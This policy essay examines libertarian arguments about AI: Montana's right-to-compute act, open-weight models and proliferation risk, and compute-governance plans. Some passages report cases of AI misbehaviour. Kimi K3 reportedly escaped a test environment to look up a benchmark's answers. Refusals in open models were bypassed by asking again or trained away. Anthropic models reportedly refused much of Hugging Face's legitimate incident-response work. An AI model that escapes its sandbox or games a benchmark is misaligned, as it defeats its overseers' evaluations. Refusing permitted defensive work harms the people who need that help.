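Writers at the Mises Institute, which favours private property over the state almost everywhere, would reject Ball's bargain. Mises Wire's *We're Freaking Doomed without Freedom from State Rule* says AI could be one of history's great liberating tools if it stays dispersed, but could become "the most efficient instrument of tyranny ever devised" if it fuses with the state. The article lists genocides and famines that states have caused, in words it attributes to Higgs, and calls the harm from anarchy "wholly conjectural". Somalia is a counterexample. After its government collapsed in 1991, fighting between militias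 helped cause a famine that killed more than 200,000 people.

Export controls also divide people on the market-friendly right. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation opposes much AI regulation but wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Even a minimal state has to defend its citizens, so a libertarian can accept such controls if the chips would strengthen a hostile army. Others object that once a government controls who may buy chips, it will soon want to track every chip.

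### When the power is private

Stigler wrote that even the mightiest citizen does not share the state's power to coerce. The East India Company is hard to reconcile with that claim. It was a private business with shareholders in London, but by the early 1800s it had an army of around 200,000 men and governed much of India. An AI company with a secretly loyal military system, as in the plot that Davidson and colleagues describe, could also use force.

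Libertarians usually reply that the Company had a royal charter and a legal monopoly, so the state created the problem. They add that the law already forbids companies to use force. Both replies are strong as long as the government is more powerful than any company, but they don't help much if a company controls the weapons the government would need to enforce the law.

Most private power is milder than this. A review for the Cato Institute treats the rules of social media sites as private governance, which the sites offer users as part of the product. Users who dislike the rules can leave, which citizens of a country often cannot do. But leaving is harder when all their friends or customers stay. Monteiro (2026) would therefore divide power within a platform between the company and its communities, through an agreement reached by collective bargaining. The law could protect platforms from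 lawsuits over users' posts only if they share power in this way, although many libertarians would see that as indirect state control.

Hayek's argument against central planning also applies to monopolies. He called monopoly a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, and said that few people like it when they see it. If one AI company made decisions for most of the economy, its executives would know no more than a government ministry would about local details, such as which steamers are half-empty.

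### Why authority comes back

Barlow hoped that people online would govern themselves by the Golden Rule. Grimmelmann and Sobel, in *No Mods, No Masters*, call this a mirage. They argue that moderators, who remove posts and ban users, are mostly settling disputes between members, and that only a bureaucracy can do this for a very large community. They compare the development of these bureaucracies to the way several unrelated animals evolved the body of a crab.

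Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, promised in 2020 to allow almost anything legal. Within weeks its chief executive listed things users could not post, including obscene usernames and pictures of faeces. Wikipedia began as an encyclopedia that anyone could edit and now has elected administrators and a committee that works much like a court. In 2022 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight AI models, blocked downloads of a model that a researcher had trained on millions of posts from an extremist forum.

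Getting rid of a bureaucracy can also leave one person in charge. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he dismissed much of the staff who enforced its rules and often made the decisions himself. Twitter had fewer rules than before, but its users depended more on his opinions. In June 2023, for example, he publicly overruled employees who had restricted a documentary about gender, and the head of the safety team resigned.

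Srinivasan answers that people should be able to leave. In *The Network State* (2022), he imagines online communities that acquire land and eventually diplomatic recognition, and whose citizens have all chosen to join. These communities may well develop bureaucracies, but a citizen who disliked one community could move to another, so rulers would have to compete for citizens. This is a reasonable reply to Grimmelmann and Sobel, who show that authority returns but not that it has to be a monopoly.

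Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independently run servers, shows how authority can remain divided. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, studied such networks in an article introduced on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Each server has its own moderators and can block any other server. When Gab, a network with many far-right users, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, most servers blocked it. No one could expel Gab from the whole network, but users on other servers did not have to read its posts.

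This arrangement suits speech, because people can protect themselves by not listening. It would be much less useful against someone who made a virus with an open-weight model, because people who refused to deal with him could still catch it.

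## What would a legal right to compute protect?

In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to pass a right-to-compute law, which limits the government's power to restrict how people own and use computers. Its sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had won a law in 2023 to protect Bitcoin miners, who earn new coins by running computers that process payments in the currency. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that the newer law goes well beyond cryptocurrency.

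### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana lawmakers based the act on the state constitution's rights to acquire and possess property and to free expression. They declared in Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings -- intent* (2025) that these rights include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. The act's main rule, in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), requires any government restriction on people's lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

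Lawyers call this kind of test strict scrutiny. American judges usually apply a much easier test to economic laws, upholding them if they can think of any sensible reason, even one the legislature never mentioned. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* argues that most state AI laws would pass the easier test without any evidence. Montana's test requires the government to supply evidence, so a town that banned powerful home servers to prevent fraud would have to show why punishing fraud was not enough. The law professor Adam Winkler found that federal courts still upheld about 30% of the laws they subjected to strict scrutiny between 1990 and 2003.

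Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) includes hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and even analog tools among computational resources. The act's legal test applies to permits, conditions and tests as well as outright bans, whether the state, a county or a city imposes them.

The act lists four compelling interests:

- making sure that operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure have a risk management policy
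- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centres

The list is open-ended, so the state could argue that preventing an engineered plague is compelling too.

Montana has a separate rule for critical infrastructure, which by MultiState's count covers 22 kinds of facility, including power plants and water systems. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), anyone who uses AI to make important decisions at such a facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard.

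Zolnikov's original bill, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), was stricter about this. It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a backup plan every year. Lawmakers removed both requirements. An operator can now write the policy after the AI has started running a dam, and the act does not require that anyone be able to switch the AI off.

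### Lessons from the encryption cases

Defenders of a right to compute can draw on the 1990s disputes over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. Under the munitions rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged, officials let the engineer Philip Karn export a book of encryption programs but not a disk containing the same programs. In 1996 a federal judge upheld their decision.

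In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court in 1999 upheld, by two votes to one, a ruling that source code is speech. The majority objected to a licensing system for encryption that let officials refuse permission on vague grounds, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. American judges are especially suspicious of such systems, which they call prior restraints, because they make people get the government's permission before they speak. The majority did not rule out all controls on encryption.

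The court that decided this appeal also covers Montana, but its decision is not a binding precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and Bernstein's lawsuit ended in 2003 without a final answer. *Junger v. Daley*, the other appeals case, still stands, but it lets the government regulate what code does under a test that is easier for the government to meet than Montana's.

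An AI company could use these cases to challenge a licensing law that let officials refuse a license to anyone they chose. The cases would be much less useful against a law with clear standards, deadlines and appeals, which is roughly what Amodei says he wants.

### Which states have followed Montana?

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, adopted a version of Montana's act in August 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* copies the main rule word for word, with blanks for each state's name and constitution. It omits the separate duty on operators of critical infrastructure but still lists such a duty as a compelling interest.

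Montana appears to be the only state that has enacted a general right to compute. New Hampshire came closest to joining it. A House committee backed its bill 15 to 0 and the House passed it on 11 March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that the bill did not become law. Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Abundance Institute, a group that campaigns for such laws, report that the bill's sponsor had an AI tool testify aloud at a hearing, and that the House had killed an earlier proposal to put the right in the state constitution.

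Ohio's bill has been through a committee, but the full House had not passed it by August 2026, according to the Ohio House's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The bill will expire if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* borrows heavily from Montana's text. Both even cite an international AI standard numbered 4200, apparently a misprint for 42001. But Ohio's bill would restrict only state agencies and local governments, and it expressly excludes the legislature.

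Elsewhere the idea has made little progress. In late April 2026, the Local Solutions Support Center, which defends the powers of local governments, counted five right-to-compute bills in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026). Only New Hampshire's was still moving. The others included a bill in South Carolina and one in Virginia, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists as dead. A similar measure in Idaho never got out of committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. In April 2025, Arizona passed a much narrower law that stops local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home.

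### Federal law

A state right to compute cannot block federal regulation, because valid federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution. Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Courts will also set aside a state law if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or if it would defeat the federal law's purpose. The Montana Legislature included a clause in the act stating that nothing in it overrides federal law.

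If Congress passed Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence, companies in Montana would have to obey it despite the Montana act. They could still challenge the ban under the federal Constitution, with arguments like Bernstein's.

Congress could also advance libertarian aims by barring states from licensing AI models. President Trump signed an order against burdensome state AI laws in December 2025, but an order by itself cannot cancel state laws. The order also listed kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure" (Tech Policy Press, 2026). A right to compute is supposed to restrain laws of that kind.

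### Three imagined rules

Suppose a Montana agency with authority to regulate AI adopts three rules. Developers must report any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. They must get a licence before starting such a run. Every AI chip in the state must have a switch that lets officials turn it off remotely.

Almost everyone would fall below the threshold. An H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so a developer would need about 29,000 of them running for 100 days to reach it. At $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost over $1.1 billion.

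The reporting rule would probably survive. A company that files a report can still train its model, so a court might decide that the rule does not restrict the use of computers. If the court did apply the full test, the agency could argue that it cannot prepare for dangerous models without knowing about them, and that requiring reports is the least restrictive way to find out. New York has enacted transparency and safety requirements for AI developers, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm. The rule would be more vulnerable if developers had to give opinions as well as facts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech and misinformation, because the law probably violated their freedom of speech.

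The licensing rule would probably fail. The act explicitly covers permits, so the agency would have to show that reporting, safety tests and lawsuits were not enough. It would also have to explain how a licence in Montana reduced the danger when a company could train the same model in Wyoming. A licence only for models trained on dangerous virus research would have a better chance, because it would target a particular harm.

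Barkley and Chinault think licences based on computing power clearly infringe the right to compute. They acknowledge that the thresholds in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, were meant for only the largest developers, but they fear that one threshold makes it easier to impose a lower one later. That could happen, though in Montana each new threshold would have to pass the test again.

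The off-switch rule would be the hardest to defend. It would apply to every owner of an AI chip, including a university that had done nothing dangerous, and a hacker who got control of the switch could shut down a hospital's computers. The agency could have tried a narrower measure, such as a court order to shut down a particular data centre. Opponents would also point out that lawmakers had removed a shutdown requirement from the original bill, though a court could infer little from this about switches in chips. That requirement gave the switch to the operator of a power plant or a dam, and lawmakers may have rejected it because of the cost to operators.

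All three predictions are uncertain, partly because the main rule's wording is ambiguous. It applies to a restriction "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read these words as a description of every restriction on computing, or as a condition, so that a company would first have to prove that the restriction violated one of those rights. The licensing rule might then survive, since judges have long allowed governments to regulate dangerous property.

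Montana's judges also decide what the state constitution protects, whatever lawmakers declare. In 2012 the state's supreme court refused to apply strict scrutiny to limits on selling medical marijuana, although sellers and patients had invoked constitutional rights to work and to seek health.

The legislature could get around the act more easily than an agency could. An ordinary law cannot bind later legislatures, so lawmakers could introduce licences and exempt those licences from the test. A constitutional amendment, like the one New Hampshire's House rejected, would give much stronger protection.

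### Who benefits?

The main criticism of these laws is that they restrain governments but not the companies that control most people's devices and cloud services. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for about a month. A right to compute would not have helped, because no government had restricted Parler.

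Barkley and Chinault warn that limits on private computing could force people to rely on centralised cloud providers. This is a good reason to protect home computers from the state, but many people already rely on those providers because they cannot afford the hardware to run the best models. If Amazon closes their accounts, the Montana act does not help them. Many libertarians would not want it to, because Amazon owns its servers and customers can go elsewhere. Other laws limit what companies may do to their customers' devices. In 2024, for example, Oregon banned manufacturers from using software to block independent repairs.

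Critics also think the laws will mostly protect large data centres. Gizmodo reports a worry that the laws will help big corporations by making it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects. New Hampshire's House passed its bill in the same week it killed proposed safeguards for data centres and AI, according to Business NH Magazine. Some supporters openly want to protect data centres. The libertarian Reason Foundation complained in *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) that the bill's exception for public nuisances would let hostile towns raise costs for data centres after companies had built them.

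ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) argues that governments could still act against fraud, deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, so the right is not a special exemption for AI companies. Barkley and Chinault add that the right covers phones, laptops and home servers as well as large AI models.

Both replies are accurate, but they don't fully answer the criticism. A town could use the nuisance exception against a data centre that kept its neighbours awake, but probably not against one that raised their electricity bills. A student with a laptop has the same right as Microsoft, but few governments are trying to restrict laptops, while many towns are trying to restrict data centres. Companies that build data centres also have more money for lawsuits, so they will probably use the right more than anyone else, at least until a government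 tries to control what people run at home.

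## Does putting powerful AI in many hands spread power or danger?

People who run AI on their own machines mostly run open-weight models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameters of their best ones. No official or company can switch these models off, which is why libertarians like them and people who fear misuse do not.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Thiel cites, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (useful) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball by luck.

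A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way for anyone to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. No government could keep that secret for long or remove all the glass. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city, out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom. Bostrom calls people who would do such things even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million belongs to this group, it has over 8,000 members worldwide.

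His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

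Police usually deter crime by catching people afterwards, and a society can survive the crimes they miss. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, some attackers would not care about punishment and even a few missed attacks would be too many, so police would have to stop people while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, and AI screens the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have this system for less than 1% of its output. Some dangers would also require global governance, because a virus released in one unwatched country could kill people everywhere.

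Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim it is true. He also discusses narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a DNA-making machine.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also worried that extreme cases make bad policy. Tests now show that AI models are getting much better at hacking, but they don't measure actual harm, which is what Hanson asked about.

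### How the risk grows with the number of actors

When many people can each do something independently, the chance that at least one of them does it approaches certainty as their number grows. If each of n actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one.

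| Actors | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

For 10,000 actors to be as safe as ten, each would have to be about a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The formula assumes the actors are independent, but people who use the same few AI models are not. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no available model can help anyone make a deadly virus. In the other 10% of cases the models can help, and each actor then has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each actor's overall chance is still 0.01%, but the yearly risk from 10,000 actors is now about 10% instead of 63%. This is only partly reassuring, because about ten actors a year would succeed if the models can help. Attackers also copy each other, and Bostrom expects one destroyed city would give others the idea.

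The calculation also holds defences fixed. If defenders stopped 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed, the risk from 10,000 actors would fall from 63% to about 1%. Bostrom allows for this, describing vulnerabilities that open when someone discovers an easy means of destruction and close when protection becomes affordable. Software companies can fix a flaw within days and send the fix to everyone, whereas a vaccine takes months to make and people have to agree to take it.

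The assumption that one act is enough to cause a catastrophe matters most. If it took five separate successes in the same year, the risk from 10,000 actors would be about 0.4%. Bostrom similarly argues that most cities would probably survive if five people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but that civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same five could make a virus that killed billions. So the argument for keeping AI in few hands is much stronger for engineered pandemics than for hacking, where a single attack might close a hospital but would rarely endanger a country.

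Finally, the formula uses the same p for every actor and covers only one kind of disaster. Ten governments with exclusive access to the best AI would cause fewer accidental or criminal disasters than 10,000 unknown users, but any of those governments could use that access to rule without consent.

### What open-weight models add to freedom

A law firm may not want to send its clients' secrets to OpenAI, and a newspaper may not want a company to know who it is investigating. Both could run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending data to the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that users can adapt such a model to their needs and rely on it, since the developer cannot change or withdraw it.

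Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people who have used this independence. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

The best open-weight models are far too large for a phone. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Even if each parameter takes half a byte, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so an owner would need at least 18 chips, at a cost of about $720,000. A medium-sized company could afford that, but hardly any household could. Most people who want a private version would have to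 rent it from a small hosting company that promised not to keep their data.

Open weights also make censorship harder. The owner of a chatbot can change its answers overnight, as happened with Grok, but nobody can secretly change a copy on someone else's disk. Users can also undo censorship that the developer built in. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. It then published the retrained model.

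Defenders of encryption have long argued that it protects even people who never use it, and the same may be true of private AI. If many ordinary people use a private option, the police cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt. People who don't use it could still switch to it if their usual provider began to spy on them, which gives the provider a reason not to.

The first part of this argument is weaker for AI than for encryption. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on encryption for more than a billion people, who did not have to do or pay anything. Few people will buy 18 chips, so someone who does may well attract attention. The second part holds with far fewer users, because a company can lose customers to a private rival even if most people don't know how that rival works.

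### What they take away

When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, ban customers and repair a safeguard that fails. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company noticed the activity and banned the accounts. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could have noticed the activity or cut off their access.

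Developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the parameters can train the refusals away. Attackers may not need to retrain the model. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, it occasionally refused, and the testers simply asked again. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

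A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew attention for escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could correct this behavior in its next model, but not in the copies people already had.

Publishing a model's parameters also doesn't reveal how the developer made it. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the usual definition of open source requires. This matters to anyone who fears secret loyalties, because Lamerton and Roger's auditors did best when they could check the training data, which users of most open-weight models can't do.

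### How far behind are open models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. Epoch AI, a research group, compares general ability on its own index. AISI measured only hacking ability, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

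| Source | Ability | Open model | Behind the closed frontier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (on 3 December 2026) |
| Raschka | General | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days (on 3 December 2026) |
| Epoch AI | General | The best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

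AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models have been catching up at hacking. All these figures leave out companies' unreleased models, so the companies may be further ahead.

Meta made the best-known open models in 2023 and 2024, but Chinese companies now make most of the strongest ones. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December 2026. Mozilla reports that officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

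The Chinese models may depend on American ones more than these figures suggest. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. If the accusation is true and the practice is common, American companies could slow rivals that release open models by restricting access to their own.

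### An attempt to remove one dangerous skill

Moonshot tried to publish a powerful model without making hackers much more powerful. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more training, and it published the parameters on 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

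The extra training would have raised the score by 57 points, and removing the material reduced that gain by fewer than ten. This is probably because a model that is good at programming is already good at much of what hackers do. On a general coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Removing material might work better in biology, where a model can be useful to most people without knowing much about dangerous viruses. But somebody with the model's parameters could still try to train the missing knowledge back in.

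Moonshot's restraint may not have changed what attackers could get. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. The many-actors calculation therefore applies to developers as well as users, since one developer can publish a skill that all the others withhold. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. If enough people can each decide to publish something, somebody probably will, even when most of them think it unwise.

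### Do open models help attackers or defenders more?

Open models can now carry out a good part of a cyberattack by themselves. The UK's AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, the model reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

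Attacks with open models are also cheap. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro did not get as far. But the networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so these results show what a model can do to a neglected system and are weak evidence of what it could do to a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

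In the best-known real case of 2026, an open model helped the defenders rather than the attacker. In July an AI agent broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack came from closed OpenAI models, including one not yet released. Hugging Face's engineers first asked Anthropic's models to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the engineers had to submit real attack commands, and the safety filters could not distinguish the engineers from an attacker. They instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, so they also avoided sending stolen passwords to an outside company.

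One incident cannot show that open models help defenders more than attackers. A company with closed models could also solve Hugging Face's problem by vetting customers and giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But Hugging Face needed help at once, and most companies that hackers attack are far less well known, so a target such as a small-town hospital would have a harder time getting onto a list of trusted defenders.

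AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. If defenders get the best closed models first, they have four to seven months to find and fix flaws before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. This is a good argument for tolerating open models that are somewhat behind, provided defenders use the time, but many organisations take longer than that to install fixes that already exist.

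AISI warns that its tests support no conclusions about abilities other than hacking. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because the many-actors argument is strongest for engineered viruses. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 would attempt every biology task shows that the model's safeguards were weak, but not how much the model would help a would-be terrorist build a working weapon, which also takes laboratory skill and materials.

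### Does AI centralise power anyway?

Open weights might fail to spread power even if no user is dangerous. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, considers this possibility in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). In the 1960s, computers were huge machines that many people on the left associated with IBM and the military. Californian hobbyists believed that small, cheap computers could free people instead, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. AI has so far become more centralised, because companies make it more intelligent by using more chips, data and electricity, so the best systems run in ever larger data centres. Barak worries that the few organisations able to afford these systems could take all the economic value the systems create, and that concentrated power could be the default.

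He nevertheless thinks that people, institutions and legislators can choose otherwise. More computing makes AI more intelligent but does not determine who may use it or who receives the profits. He doubts that central control could be a temporary stage towards a decentralised future, since bloody revolutions have often led to authoritarian governments.

Barak is right that large data centres don't settle who is in charge. Open weights separate the company that makes a model from the companies that run it, so if one host raises its prices or bans a customer, another can offer the same model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled in late March. But hosts need data centres too, and a government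 that wanted to stop all of them could go to the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips.

Having the same model also does not make people equally powerful. Somebody with 18 chips can run one copy of Kimi K3, while a company with a million chips can run more than 55,000. This gives the company an enormous advantage if the two are competing to win a market, influence an election or defend a network. The supply of new open models depends on large companies too. Moonshot and Amazon can stop publishing them whenever they like, and Plan A would have governments end new releases after 2030.

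Much of what people want from AI does not require having a better model than anyone else. A clinic that reads X-rays needs a model that is good enough, and loses nothing if Google has a better one. The price of a given level of ability also keeps falling, so ordinary people can afford more capable models each year, even as the most advanced ones move further out of their reach. Open weights can therefore protect privacy and independent thought quite well, but they would be a poor defence against a government with far more chips.

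Making a virus may also require only a good enough model. If so, open weights could spread the ability to attack more evenly than the ability to defend. Vaccines, air filters and other defences could reduce this imbalance, but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

A disaster caused with an open model might also end the freedom to use one. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes "Decentralised mayhem", in which a group of researchers breaks an open model's safeguards and hackers use the unrestricted versions to cause chaos. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the publication of large models. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* reports Dean Ball's view that a world dominated by open weights ends with the state supplying AI. Ball now works at OpenAI, which competes with open models, and a scenario is not evidence,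 but Higgs's history of emergencies gives libertarians their own reason to take the possibility seriously. In Bostrom's example, after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

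## Would controlling AI chips require a surveillance state?

People who want governments to restrict AI usually start with chips. Models and training methods can be shared as files or scientific papers, so controlling them would require officials to watch what people copy and read. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Compute governance, or regulating AI by tracking, limiting or controlling its chips, therefore looks like a way to restrain the most dangerous projects and leave everyone else alone.

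Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the most powerful AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. The power needs of the leading machines had been doubling every year.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should guard AI chips much as they guard the uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. Critics reply that an authority able to find every chip and check what each one is doing would already have much of what a surveillance state needs.

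### What Plan A would do

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out the most detailed proposal of this kind, Plan A, a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors, who include Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, call the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction.

The two governments do not trust each other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. Plan A has five main rules for chips:

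- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy the chips also register, and need permission to resell them.
- Data centres register, and have to be very secure against hackers.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
- The chips eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time. Until that software is ready, the governments use cruder switches.

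The governments would also look for chips that companies already own. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that most of these are in giant data centres, and that sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead inspectors to others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of all chips this way. Each government would then move the chips it found to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could inspect.

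Each government could also destroy much of the other's computing power, but it would lose its own as a result. The proposal's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear strategy. To make the threat credible, China would put data centres in Canada and the United States would put some in Mongolia, where the other side could easily reach them.

Plan A argues that its proposal would make tyranny less likely. It expects that if the present race continues and somebody manages to align a superintelligent AI, a tiny group will control the world's only army of such AIs for some months. Under the proposal, companies would publish their research methods, and the two governments would raise a limit on AI abilities step by step, so that rivals could catch up with the leader. Plan A expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leading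 company's compute by 2035. The ban on training new open-weight models works against this aim, but Plan A hopes that many competing companies would prevent censorship almost as well as open-weight models would.

Boaz Barak, who worries that AI centralises power, praised Plan A for sharing information instead of restricting it. But the plan would spread power among companies more than among governments. Even if ten companies competed with each other, either of two governments could shut them down.

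### Alexander's defence

Alexander helped write parts of Plan A, so he is not a neutral judge of it. He replies to people who call it a global panopticon that governments have regulated other industries this way for decades. In Astral Codex Ten, he compares AI chips with controlled medicines such as Xanax. The factories that make Xanax and the pharmacies that sell it register and submit to inspections. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and nobody thinks the rules have produced a dictatorship.

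Alexander guesses that Plan A would make chips a few percent more expensive, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year anyway. If American industries were ranked by how annoying their regulations are, a rough average of opinions is that the plan would move the chip industry from about the middle to around the 95th percentile. Alexander's own estimate was from the 40th percentile to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th.

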